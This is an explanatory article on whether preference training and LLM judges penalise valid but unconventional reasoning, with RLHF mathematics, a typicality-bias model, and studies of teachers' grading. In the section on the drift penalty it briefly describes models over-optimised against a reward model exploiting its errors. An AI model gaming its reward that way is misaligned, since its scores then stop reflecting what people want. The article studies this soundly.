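# Does training on annotators' preferences make AI models penalise correct answers reached by unconventional reasoning?

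## The claim, and how human judgements become a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then adjust them using judgements of quality, a process called preference training. Typically, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer that raters pick. Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labellers, are people paid to compare, score or label what a model writes. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT.

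Developers also use human judgements to train models on mathematics and other multi-step problems. Valid reasoning on these problems can be unconventional, in the sense that a typical rater would not expect it for the problem at hand. One worry about preference training is that raters give such reasoning too little credit, and that models learn this penalty and end up solving problems in a narrower range of ways.

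### One problem, four correct answers

In a knockout tournament, the loser of each match is eliminated. With 64 players, it takes 63 matches to find a champion, and there are several ways to work this out.

The expected way to count the matches is to add up the rounds. Sixty-four players make 32 matches, the 32 winners make 16 more, and so on down to the final, for a total of 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63. *Winning at Wimbledon solution* (2009), from the mathematics magazine Plus, begins the same way with the 128 players in a Wimbledon singles event and gets 127.

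An unexpected way to count the matches is to ignore the rounds. Each match eliminates exactly one player, and 63 players must be eliminated, so there are 63 matches. This argument is valid, and it is more general than adding up the rounds. A blog post, Math-Frolic's *An "Exemplary" Solution* (2015), poses the same puzzle with 25 teams. Adding up the rounds then requires keeping track of the team that sits out whenever the number is odd (12 + 6 + 3 + 2 + 1), while counting losers gives 24 immediately.

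Now suppose somebody writes, "The champion has to beat all the other players, there are 63 of them, so there are 63 matches." This is a lucky answer, because the number is right but the reasoning is wrong. The champion plays only six matches.

The last example, the opaque answer, gives 63 after half a page of undefined symbols and skipped steps. It may contain a sound proof, but no reader can check it.

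A grader is right to mark down the lucky answer, and giving it full marks would be over-crediting. Marking down the opaque answer is also defensible, at least where the work is meant to convince somebody, but the objection is to its legibility (how easily a person can follow and check the reasoning), not its novelty. Only a low mark for the loser-counting argument would be the alleged fault of under-crediting, which means giving valid work a lower score than it deserves.

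In practice these cases are easy to confuse. The loser-counting argument and the lucky one both come down to 64 − 1, and a hurried rater could mistake one for the other. So a finding that raters give low marks to unusual solutions supports the claim only if someone has first established that the solutions were valid and that a competent reader could follow them.

Surprise does not always count against a solution, either. Alfred Posamentier's problem-solving book, which the Math-Frolic post recommends, calls the laborious method "common" and the neat one "exemplary". The blogger expects most readers to know the tournament puzzle already, and a rater who has seen it before might prefer the short argument. Whether raters penalise unexpected reasoning has to be tested, and the answer could differ between a clever trick they recognise and a strange route they do not.

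### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard three-step recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on example questions and answers, about 10,000 of them in the early recipe, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect annotators' comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers score higher.

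The comparisons lose information early. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the developers broke each ranking into pairs. Other developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the response is usually reduced to "chosen" and "rejected". The record is then the same whether a rater found the loser-counting argument slightly less comfortable to read or thought it was wrong.

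To turn pairs into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a score *r* and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it to minimise

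$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

a quantity that shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's.

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer the round-by-round solution to the tournament problem over the loser-counting one, though both are correct. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if the 60 had preferred it because the other solution contained a mistake. No point on the scale stands for "correct", since adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. Lambert makes the related point that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives shown. The answers in a comparison may all be right or all be wrong. Typicality bias, a rater's preference for familiar text when quality is equal, would enter the training signal as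 a small gap of this kind.

In the last step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* an answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The first term rewards high scores. The second penalises the model for moving away from π_ref, where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far its distribution of answers has moved and β sets the strength of the penalty.

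Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimised too far against it will exploit its errors. Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against the first reward model and also scored it with the second. Scores from both rose until about 150,000 training samples, after which gains on the first no longer carried over to the second.

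The drift penalty also affects unconventional reasoning, whatever raters think of it. The penalty is largest when the new model gives high probability to text that the old model rarely produced, so it discourages training from making a rare solution method common. A model that seldom counts losers after training may simply have seldom done so before.

Some developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that DPO still has a reward, which is implicit in the probabilities the model assigns to answers.

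The rater can also be an LLM judge, a language model that a developer instructs to grade or compare outputs. In a widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, the judge receives a question and two answers, writes a short explanation and then declares a winner or a tie. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, so accuracy is one of six and originality nominally counts in an answer's favour.

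Model judges are appealing largely because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's under a cent. He also offers the rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while a model's are consistent but biased. If human raters differ at random over the loser-counting argument, their differences largely cancel in a big dataset. A model judge with a slight bias against the argument would repeat that bias in every comparison.

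### Grading the answer and grading the steps

For problems with a definite answer, developers can use feedback on correctness instead of asking people which solution they prefer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), a study from OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, which in competition mathematics a program can check against the known answer. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. There was no simple way to automate this, so OpenAI paid people to label the steps and used the labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which estimates the probability that each step is correct.

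A pure answer check treats all four tournament solutions alike, so it cannot under-credit the loser-counting argument or catch the lucky one. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that solutions which reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning "will be misgraded". The Plus solution contains a small example. When it extends the sum to 1,024 players, it gives the first term as 502 instead of 512. The printed terms add up to 1,013, but the stated total is 1,023, which is correct. An answer check would pass this line, but a careful step labeller would stop at it.

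Labelling a step as correct differs from stating a preference. When comparing two correct solutions, a rater can prefer the other one to the loser-counting argument without calling that argument wrong. This isn't a mistake, because the rater was asked which answer is better. But a rater who labels the step "each match removes exactly one player" as incorrect has made a mistake, and another person can show it. Step labels therefore seem to leave less room for taste, though how much less depends on the wording of the instructions. The labellers of PRM800K, OpenAI's published set of step labels, could reject a step as "unreasonable" as well as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues count it as an advantage of process supervision that it encourages models to follow "a process endorsed by humans". That helps against lucky and opaque answers, but it less clearly helps valid reasoning that people are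 slow to endorse.

The way a PRM's step scores combine can magnify a doubt about one step. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities together to get the probability that every step is correct. Take the round-by-round solution as six steps, each scored at 0.98: the product is 0.89. The loser-counting solution has only two, and if both score 0.98 it comes out ahead, at 0.96. But let the unfamiliar step slip below about 0.90 and the order reverses. Multiplication favours short arguments, and it also lets a single unusual move sink one. (The scores are again invented; the multiplication is OpenAI's.)

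A penalty on unusual steps could arise with no rater involved. Because human step labels are expensive, some researchers generate them automatically. Zhong and colleagues describe the common method, in which a model finishes a partial solution many times and the latest step is scored by how often the finished versions reach the right answer. A valid step would score badly if the model could not continue correctly from it. Outcome supervision has a similar problem when developers train a reward model on the results of answer checks instead of using the checks directly. If unusual solutions in its training data were mostly wrong, the reward model may learn to treat unusualness itself as a sign of error. In either case, the penalty would look much like one caused by annotators' preferences, despite its different origin.

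Preference training is also no longer the main way models learn to solve mathematical problems. Lambert traces the shift to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the training signal comes from automatic checks of answers or running code. DeepSeek R1, the model that made the method famous, had a long stage of this training. At the end, its developers mixed reasoning problems scored by checks with general prompts scored by reward models trained on preferences. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly have an LLM judge score the work against a list of criteria. So the claim applies most strongly to work that can't be checked automatically, such as an open-ended argument or a proof written in ordinary prose.

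### The four links in the claim

"Preference training penalises unconventional reasoning" is really a chain of four statements:

1. Raters give unconventional reasoning less credit than equally valid conventional reasoning.
2. Reward models trained on those judgements reproduce the penalty.
3. Language models trained against those reward models come to avoid unconventional reasoning.
4. The same language models, when they serve as judges, mark it down in the work of others.

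None of these links guarantees the next. Raters might dislike the loser-counting argument, but the training data might contain too few examples like it for the reward model to learn that dislike. The reward model might score the argument 0.41 lower and the language model might still use it, because another feature of those answers, perhaps brevity, raises their score by more than 0.41. The later links can also hold when the earlier ones fail. A judge may mark down an unfamiliar proof because it cannot follow the proof, even if no rater taught it to. Lambert lists several biases that researchers have found in preference data, including a liking for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's opinions, but not a dislike of unfamiliar reasoning. He reports that such biases can pass easily into the final model, which gives some reason to think a penalty would carry over from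 the first link to the third if raters had one.

No known study follows a single valid but unexpected method through the whole chain, from human raters through the reward model to the trained model's own answers and verdicts. The available evidence covers the links separately and unevenly. Studies of teachers and peer reviewers bear on the first link only by analogy, since those graders are not paid raters of model outputs. Labelling instructions show what a company asked raters to do, which may differ from what they did. Giving a reward model valid but unusual solutions tests the second link directly, but a low score could come from the raters, the automatic labels or the reward model's inability to follow the argument. Measurements of how many different methods a model uses before and after training bear on the third link, although the drift penalty and answer-based rewards could also explain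 any narrowing. Experiments on LLM judges concern the fourth link and usually do not establish where the judge's habits came from.

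## Theory: how a mild liking for the familiar could become a penalty

In theory, a slight preference for familiar text among raters could be enough to make a trained model abandon unconventional reasoning, because training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in what the model writes. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument in full to explain mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same output every time. In its opening example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time. Most of the paper's examples are jokes, stories and poems, but the mathematics covers any prompt with several good answers, including a problem with several correct solutions.

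### Familiarity as part of the score

Zhang and colleagues assume that the score a reward model learns from raters mixes quality with familiarity:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *r*_true is the answer's true quality. The other term uses the logarithm of the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, gives to the answer's exact wording. This stands in for familiarity because a base model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and gives typical text a high probability. The number α sets how much familiarity counts. If α is zero, raters respond only to quality.

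There are several psychological reasons to expect α to be positive. Zhang and colleagues cite the mere-exposure effect (people come to like what they meet often) and the availability heuristic (what comes easily to mind seems more likely). They also cite evidence that text which is easy to process seems truer and better, and that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. Annotators who like the familiar would give too little credit to a valid but surprising answer, while annotators who relax their scrutiny would give too much to a mistake that looks familiar. Not all of these tendencies count against unconventional solutions. The loser-counting argument for the tournament is short and easy to process, so annotators might prefer it to six rounds of addition.

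### From the score to the trained model

For a single prompt, the training objective (the expected score minus a drift penalty of strength β) expands to

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_y \pi(y) = 1.$$

The standard method adds a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, then sets the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero:

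$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(*y*) gives the best possible trained model, a result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves in the same few lines:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The trained model therefore starts from the base model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Substituting the score with its familiarity term, and using the fact that exp(α log π_ref / β) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, Zhang and colleagues obtain

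$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the likely answers likelier and the unlikely ones rarer.

The exponent can be read as how many times the base model's expectations count. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes earlier work showing that training with a drift penalty is a form of Bayesian inference, in which the base model supplies the prior and the scores act as evidence. If raters are unbiased, the base model's expectations count once. Raters with a typicality bias add similar expectations as if they were new evidence. When α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the same expectations count twice.

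The formula is simple partly because it uses the same model to measure both drift and familiarity. In practice, the drift penalty usually measures distance from a model already trained on example answers, while Zhang and colleagues use a model without that training to measure familiarity. The formula also assumes perfect optimisation, which real training does not reach.

### Two correct solutions

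Suppose a problem has two equally good correct solutions. The base model writes the familiar one 90% of the time and the unusual one 10% of the time. With α = 0.5, the familiar solution scores about 1.1 higher (0.5 × ln 9). By the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater then picks it 75% of the time.

With β = 0.5 the exponent is 2. Squaring 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.81 and 0.01. The unusual solution therefore falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%, of the trained model's outputs, even though raters chose it in a quarter of their comparisons.

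A drift penalty of 0.5 is also unusually strong. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and a smaller β magnifies the raters' preference much more:

| Typicality bias α | Rater picks the familiar solution | Unusual solution after training, β = 0.5 | Unusual solution after training, β = 0.1 |
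|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.2% | 0.0002% |

So at β = 0.1, a 55–45 preference, which a rater might not notice having, does as much damage as a 75–25 preference at β = 0.5.

The magnification is the same whatever the raters' reason for preferring one answer. Slocum and colleagues show that if a share *p* of raters prefers one of two answers, the trained model's probability of giving that answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by *p*^(1/β). If 80% of raters prefer an answer, β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the trained model gives the preferred one 99.9999% of the time. They apply this to a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred samples use synthetic geometry (reasoning from the figure) and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates lead to the solution, the trained model might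 keep using the synthetic approach and failing.

The same sharpening can be useful. Slocum and colleagues point out that if raters disagree because some of them make random errors, exaggerating the majority's preference removes noise, as a majority vote would. So for unconventional reasoning, it matters a good deal whether the majority prefers the familiar solution because it is familiar or because the other one is wrong.

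### When a wrong answer outranks a right one

Now suppose the familiar solution is wrong and the unusual one is correct. Let *c* be the extra reward for being correct. The familiar solution still gets its bonus of α ln 9, so raters rank the wrong answer above the right one on average when

$$c < \alpha \ln 9,$$

which is about 1.1 when α = 0.5.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts reward units into odds. If familiarity played no part, a value of 1.1 for correctness would mean that raters preferred the correct answer 75% of the time, or by odds of 3 to 1. The familiarity bonus divides those odds by 3, so raters would choose each answer equally often. If raters would otherwise prefer the correct answer 95% of the time, the odds start at 19 to 1 and drop to about 6 to 1, so raters would still choose the correct answer 86% of the time.

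Training then amplifies the preference for whichever answer raters favour. In the 95% case with β = 0.1, it raises the correct solution from 10% of outputs to almost all of them. But if the error is subtle enough that raters would prefer the correct answer only 60% of the time without the familiarity bonus, the bonus turns odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the correct answer into 2 to 1 against it. Training then cuts the correct answer's share from 10% to about one output in 9,200.

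A large reward for correctness is therefore a good defence against wrong answers that look familiar, which are most dangerous where raters cannot easily find errors. But the reward doesn't help an unusual correct solution compete with a familiar correct one. Both receive the same reward for correctness, so even a tiny familiarity bonus decides between them. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality bias as a tiebreaker for this reason. They expect ties mainly in creative tasks, but two valid proofs of one theorem can also tie.

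### How large is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built at the chip company NVIDIA. About 200 raters in the United States scored each answer from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and, separately, for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored answers individually instead of comparing them.

Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They tested whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score, using two large base models to measure probability. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

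These numbers are in different units from the 0.5 in the example above, although they look close to it. The theory uses the log probability of a whole answer, while the estimates use the average per token (a word or piece of a word). The dramatic version of the example therefore does not follow from the measured bias. Suppose the familiar and unusual solutions are each 100 tokens long and the familiar one is nine times as probable. Their log probabilities differ by 2.2 in total but only by 0.022 per token. Multiplying 0.022 by 0.57 gives a score gap of about 0.013, so a rater would pick the familiar solution 50.3% of the time instead of 75%. After training, the unusual solution would make up about 9% of outputs at β = 0.1 and about 3% at β = 0.01.

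Real answers can differ in probability by far more than nine to one, so the bias is still noticeable in the data. A difference of one standard deviation in familiarity multiplied the odds of a higher helpfulness score by 1.42 to 1.47, which turns an even choice into roughly 59 to 41. This mild preference is enough for the theory when β is small.

It is less certain that raters prefer familiarity itself. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, and fluent, well-organised text is also more probable under a base model. HelpSteer's raters scored coherence too, and Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between coherence and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues did not match or adjust for coherence, so part of their α may be a reasonable preference for clear writing. Two answers that both score 3 on a five-point correctness scale can also differ in how correct they are.

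HelpSteer also contains little that resembles mathematical reasoning. Its prompts cover eight kinds of task, including summarising, rewriting, brainstorming and answering questions, but not mathematics. Wang and colleagues define correctness as including all the pertinent facts without errors, which suits a summary better than a proof. Correctness correlated strongly with helpfulness in the raters' scores, at 0.85 in HelpSteer and 0.94 in its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024). These correlations don't measure *c*, the value of being correct, but they make it unlikely that familiarity routinely outweighs an error the rater has noticed.

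Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler check on 2,500 pairs from each of four more datasets. Five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would be 50%. This check did not match pairs on correctness, so the result could arise because good answers are more probable than bad ones. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so the psychology of human raters cannot directly explain the pattern there.

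### Preference collapse

The drift penalty holds back rare solutions whatever raters think of them, and Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work out how strongly. They imagine a perfect reward model, one that reproduces human preferences exactly. For two answers and β = 1, their result amounts to multiplying the base model's odds by the raters' odds:

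$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds in the base model} \times \text{odds among raters}$$

If 60% of raters prefer the unusual solution in the earlier 90/10 example, training multiplies its base-model odds of 1 to 9 by the raters' odds of 3 to 2. The resulting odds are 1 to 6, a share of 14%, so the model still writes the usual solution six times out of seven, even though most raters prefer the unusual one. If the base model gives the unusual solution a probability near zero, it stays near zero however much raters like it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse".

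They looked for the conditions that produce it in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two random answers to each prompt. The reference model very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly as the text grows, and two answers of different lengths can have vastly different probabilities even when their content is similar.

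Preference collapse is a weaker threat to unconventional reasoning than its name suggests. Xiao and colleagues want a model's outputs to match the spread of human preferences, which makes sense for opinions but is not an obvious goal for methods of solving equations. Collapse also means shrinking to a negligible share, not to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, for a similar objective, that an option with some probability in the base model keeps some probability at the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the drift penalty, two answers with equal rewards keep exactly the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. If the unusual solution starts at one output for every nine of the familiar one, it stays at that ratio unless the two receive different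 rewards.

Removing the drift penalty would not solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues point out that if 51% of raters prefer one answer and training only maximises the score, the best strategy is to give that answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, even without any bias in the raters.

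### From familiar wording to familiar methods

Zhang and colleagues' α applies to the probability of a particular text, not the method it uses. The round-by-round solution to the tournament becomes improbable if someone writes it in rhyme. But the loser-counting argument is a well-known puzzle answer that may appear many times in a base model's training data, so its usual wording could be quite probable even though a typical rater would not expect it.

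The difference can even reverse the prediction. Suppose the base model uses the familiar method 90% of the time, in 90 wordings with a probability of 1% each, and the unusual method 10% of the time, always in the same wording. With an exponent of 2, the familiar method's total weight is 90 × 0.01², or 0.009, and the unusual method's is 0.1², or 0.01. Training therefore raises the unusual method from 10% of outputs to 53%, even though the bias favours familiar wording. The original 0.9/0.1 example avoids this only because it treats each method as a single text.

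To carry the result over to reasoning, researchers would have to measure the probability of each method, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that use it. They could estimate this by sampling many solutions from a base model and sorting them by method. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) offers one way to sort them. Because a model almost never writes the same solution twice, it groups solutions by whether training on one makes the other more likely. Huang and colleagues tested the grouping on correct answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using a language model to label the method in each answer. Training on one solution tended to make others that used the same method more likely, and either had little effect on solutions that used a different method or made them less likely. Problems also seem to have plenty of methods to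 compare. When Huang and colleagues asked the language model to list distinct methods for 1,000 problems, it listed at least four for every problem.

Raters would then need to compare valid solutions that use different methods but match in length and clarity. Presenting each method in both plain and unusual wording would separate a dislike of unusual wording from a dislike of unusual methods. The same raters would also need to compare correct solutions with incorrect ones, so that their preference for correctness could be measured on the same scale as their preference for familiar methods.

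If researchers had a value of α for methods, they could test the theory on a trained model. When two methods are equally good and raters are unbiased, the trained model should use them in the same ratio as the base model did. If raters favour the familiar method, a ratio of 9 to 1 should grow to 9^(1 + α/β) to 1.

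## How teachers and peer reviewers mark correct but unexpected work

The closest match to the comparison just described comes from schools. In *An Investigation of How Teachers Score Constructed-Response Mathematics Assessment Tasks*, Wang and Cai asked 274 teachers to mark 28 sixth-grade pupils' answers to seven mathematics problems. Most of the teachers were practising or trainee teachers in a city in southwest China, and 52 taught in US middle schools. Every answer used a suitable strategy and reached a correct result or a reasonable estimate. A mathematics educator had rewritten the answers clearly, so untidy work is unlikely to explain a low mark.

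The teachers marked understanding on a scale from 0 to 4, with 4 for complete understanding, 2 for partial understanding and 0 for none. These are some of the average marks from the 59 practising Chinese elementary teachers and the 52 American teachers, who taught similar material:

| Problem | Pupil's method | Chinese teachers | US teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map distance | Write a proportion and solve for *x* | 3.80 | 3.79 |
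| Map distance | Divide 12 by 3, then multiply 54 by the result | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| Map distance | Measure with a finger, then multiply 54 by the count | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Hat sales | Put the numbers into the formula for an average | 3.73 | 3.77 |
| Hat sales | Level off the weekly sales | 3.17 | 3.85 |
| Leftover blocks | 12 + 1 | 3.02 | 3.21 |
| Leftover blocks | 24 + 1 | 2.97 | 2.23 |

### Valid methods with low marks

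In the map problem, two cities 54 miles apart are 3 centimetres apart on the map, and pupils had to find the real distance between two cities 12 centimetres apart on the map. One pupil marked off the first gap with a finger, counted how many times it fitted into the second and multiplied 54 by the count. Dividing 12 by 3 uses the same idea, but the finger method scored over a point less in both countries. Some deduction seems fair, because measuring with a finger is imprecise and the problem stated both lengths. Still, the scale measured understanding, and the Chinese average of 1.71 is below the mark for partial understanding. The division method also scored well below the formal proportion, although it is just as accurate and arguably simpler.

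In the hat problem, a club sold 9, 3 and 6 hats in three weeks, and pupils had to work out how many it must sell in the fourth to average 7. The levelling method compares each week with 7. The first week is two over, the second four short and the third one short, so the fourth must be three over, which is 10. This method is exact and easy to follow. The Chinese teachers gave it about half a point less than the formula, while the American teachers gave it slightly more.

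Wang and Cai interviewed 20 of the teachers about their marks. The Chinese teachers generally said that drawings and lists did not reveal regularities, and that pupils should learn methods that generalise. Most of the Americans agreed that drawing was slow and unsophisticated, but nearly all of them said it showed clearly how the pupil was thinking. For eight answers that used drawings or other concrete strategies, the Chinese average was 2.91 and the American average 3.58. The averages were almost identical, at 3.60 and 3.62, for ten answers that used ordinary arithmetic or algebra.

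The Chinese teachers marked down valid work for its method, which they said was too elementary. That standard would favour the loser-counting argument for the tournament, which is more general. Most of the unusual solutions in this experiment were less sophisticated than the expected ones, and a teacher's low opinion of counting on fingers is weak evidence of how the same teacher would treat an unexpected but more powerful argument.

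The leftover-blocks problem is a better example of teachers giving a correct answer too little credit. A girl has some blocks, and one is left over whether she groups them in twos, threes or fours. Thirteen is a correct answer and so is 25, which one pupil found by multiplying 2 × 3 × 4 and adding 1. Nearly a third of the American teachers, who had scored drawings generously, gave this pupil a score of 0 or 1. Wang and Cai observe that the approach was less common than the others and that the problem allows several answers. Perhaps these teachers had 13 in mind and thought 25 was wrong. If so, they made a factual error and would have caught it by checking the problem again.

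Bingolbali (2011), in *Multiple Solutions to Problems in Mathematics Teaching*, surveyed about 500 classroom teachers using questionnaires that included pupils' different solutions to problems. Bingolbali concluded that the teachers did not value different solutions and had difficulty grading them. These are separate problems, since a teacher might admire an unusual solution and still not know what mark it deserves, but either can lower the mark.

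### When the grader cannot follow the method

Morgan and Watson, in *The Interpretative Nature of Teachers' Assessment of Students' Mathematics* (2002), describe how this happened with a pupil they call Steven. He was investigating which rod would make a pile topple when each rod is longer than the one below. From his experiments he derived a formula in which the toppling rod is two and a half times as long as the bottom one, so a bottom rod of 100 units gives 250.

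Steven then offered an alternative that no other pupil had used. He took the result for a bottom rod of 10 units, which was 25, and multiplied it by 10. The shortcut works because his formula makes one length proportional to the other, though he did not explain this.

Experienced teachers from English secondary schools thought aloud as they assessed work of a kind that counted towards a national examination. Charles, who understood the mathematics best, recognised the proportionality and took Steven's shortcut as a sign of good understanding. Grant was not sure the shortcut would work in other cases and suggested that Steven "may have guessed at a few". Harry said he did not understand what Steven had done and wanted a better explanation. Harry's request was reasonable, but Charles had read the same unexplained lines and supplied the explanation himself.

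This is a case study, and Morgan and Watson interviewed only 11 teachers in all, so it cannot show how often such things happen. Across the interviews, large disagreements arose mainly over work that departed from the usual form. One pupil's report received grades from B to E on a scale from A to G. Morgan and Watson also mention a teacher from Watson's earlier research who had often used unusual methods as a pupil and was more willing than her colleagues to accept them.

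### A right answer from a wrong method

Graders also disagree about correct answers reached by invalid methods. Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft, in *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades* (2011), asked 202 educators and scientists to mark a pupil who had simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. Over 20% of the graders gave no credit, 32% gave all five points, and the rest were spread almost evenly over the marks in between. Because the pupil's method was invalid, these results are not evidence about how graders treat valid but unconventional reasoning, though they are easy to mistake for it.

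Graders who gave no marks wrote that the pupil clearly did not know how to simplify fractions, and some added that a coincidence should not earn a reward. Many who gave full marks said a correct answer was enough. Others thought he might have divided properly and crossed out the digits carelessly. A few argued that it would be unfair to mark him down, because a second pupil, who had written only "16/64 = 1/4", might have used the same bad method without showing it. Over 77% of graders gave the second pupil full marks, and most of the others wanted more proof of a correct procedure.

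Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft then added two more fractions. The pupil who crossed out digits turned 25/75 into 2/7 and 13/39 into 1/9, both wrong, while the other pupil correctly wrote 1/3 for each. Graders now mostly agreed. Almost 86% gave the pupil with the correct answers all 15 points, and a similar share gave the pupil who crossed out digits 5 or fewer. They had disagreed earlier about how to mark a doubtful method, and the extra answers showed whether each pupil's method worked.

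The graders disagreed again when they learned that the instructions had been "simplify the fractions and show all work", although the pupils' answers were the same as before. Almost 80% of graders lowered the mark of the pupil who had written three correct answers without showing any work, in some cases by all 15 points. Almost 20% now gave that pupil a lower mark than the one who had crossed out digits and got two of the three answers wrong. They explained that they were also marking whether pupils had followed instructions.

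None of this tests whether graders penalise unconventional reasoning, because crossing out the sixes is not valid reasoning. The experiment shows that a single answer can reveal little about the method behind it. Asking more questions would not always help. In the tournament problem, the loser-counting argument and the lucky one both give the right answer for any number of players, so a grader would need an explanation to tell them apart.

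### Explanations that expose mistakes

Students can lose marks for explaining their reasoning, however. In *Instructors' Ideas about Problem Solving* (2001), Kuo, Heller and colleagues gave 30 physics lecturers in Minnesota two students' solutions to a problem about a stone whirling on a string. Both students found the correct force. One drew a diagram and explained each step, which revealed two mistakes that cancelled out. The other wrote three lines with no explanation. These lines also appeared in the longer solution, so the second student could have made the same mistakes without showing them.

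The lecturers split roughly evenly over which solution deserved more marks. Kuo and colleagues closely examined the interviews with six of them, all from a research university. Five said they wanted to see students' reasoning, but only one of those five marked the short solution accordingly. The others were reluctant to penalise a student who might be right, and mostly took off one to three points out of ten.

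Teaching assistants favoured the short solution more clearly. Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016), in *Physics postgraduate teaching assistants' grading approaches*, gave the same pair to 43 first-year assistants. When they marked the solutions as a quiz, 65% gave the short one the higher mark and 23% the explained one, with averages of 8.3 and 7.1 out of ten. For homework the averages were closer (7.1 and 6.7). Nine assistants thought the short solution gave enough evidence of understanding even in a quiz, and nine disagreed. Six made allowances for the time limit, and five liked its brevity.

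The teaching assistants mainly subtracted points for mistakes they could see. Over 80% graded the explained solution on its physics, where the mistakes were visible, but only about 30% graded the short one that way. The researchers had put boxes around the mistakes, which made the explained solution easier to mark down than it would be in ordinary grading. Without the boxes, a grader might miss both mistakes and prefer the explained solution.

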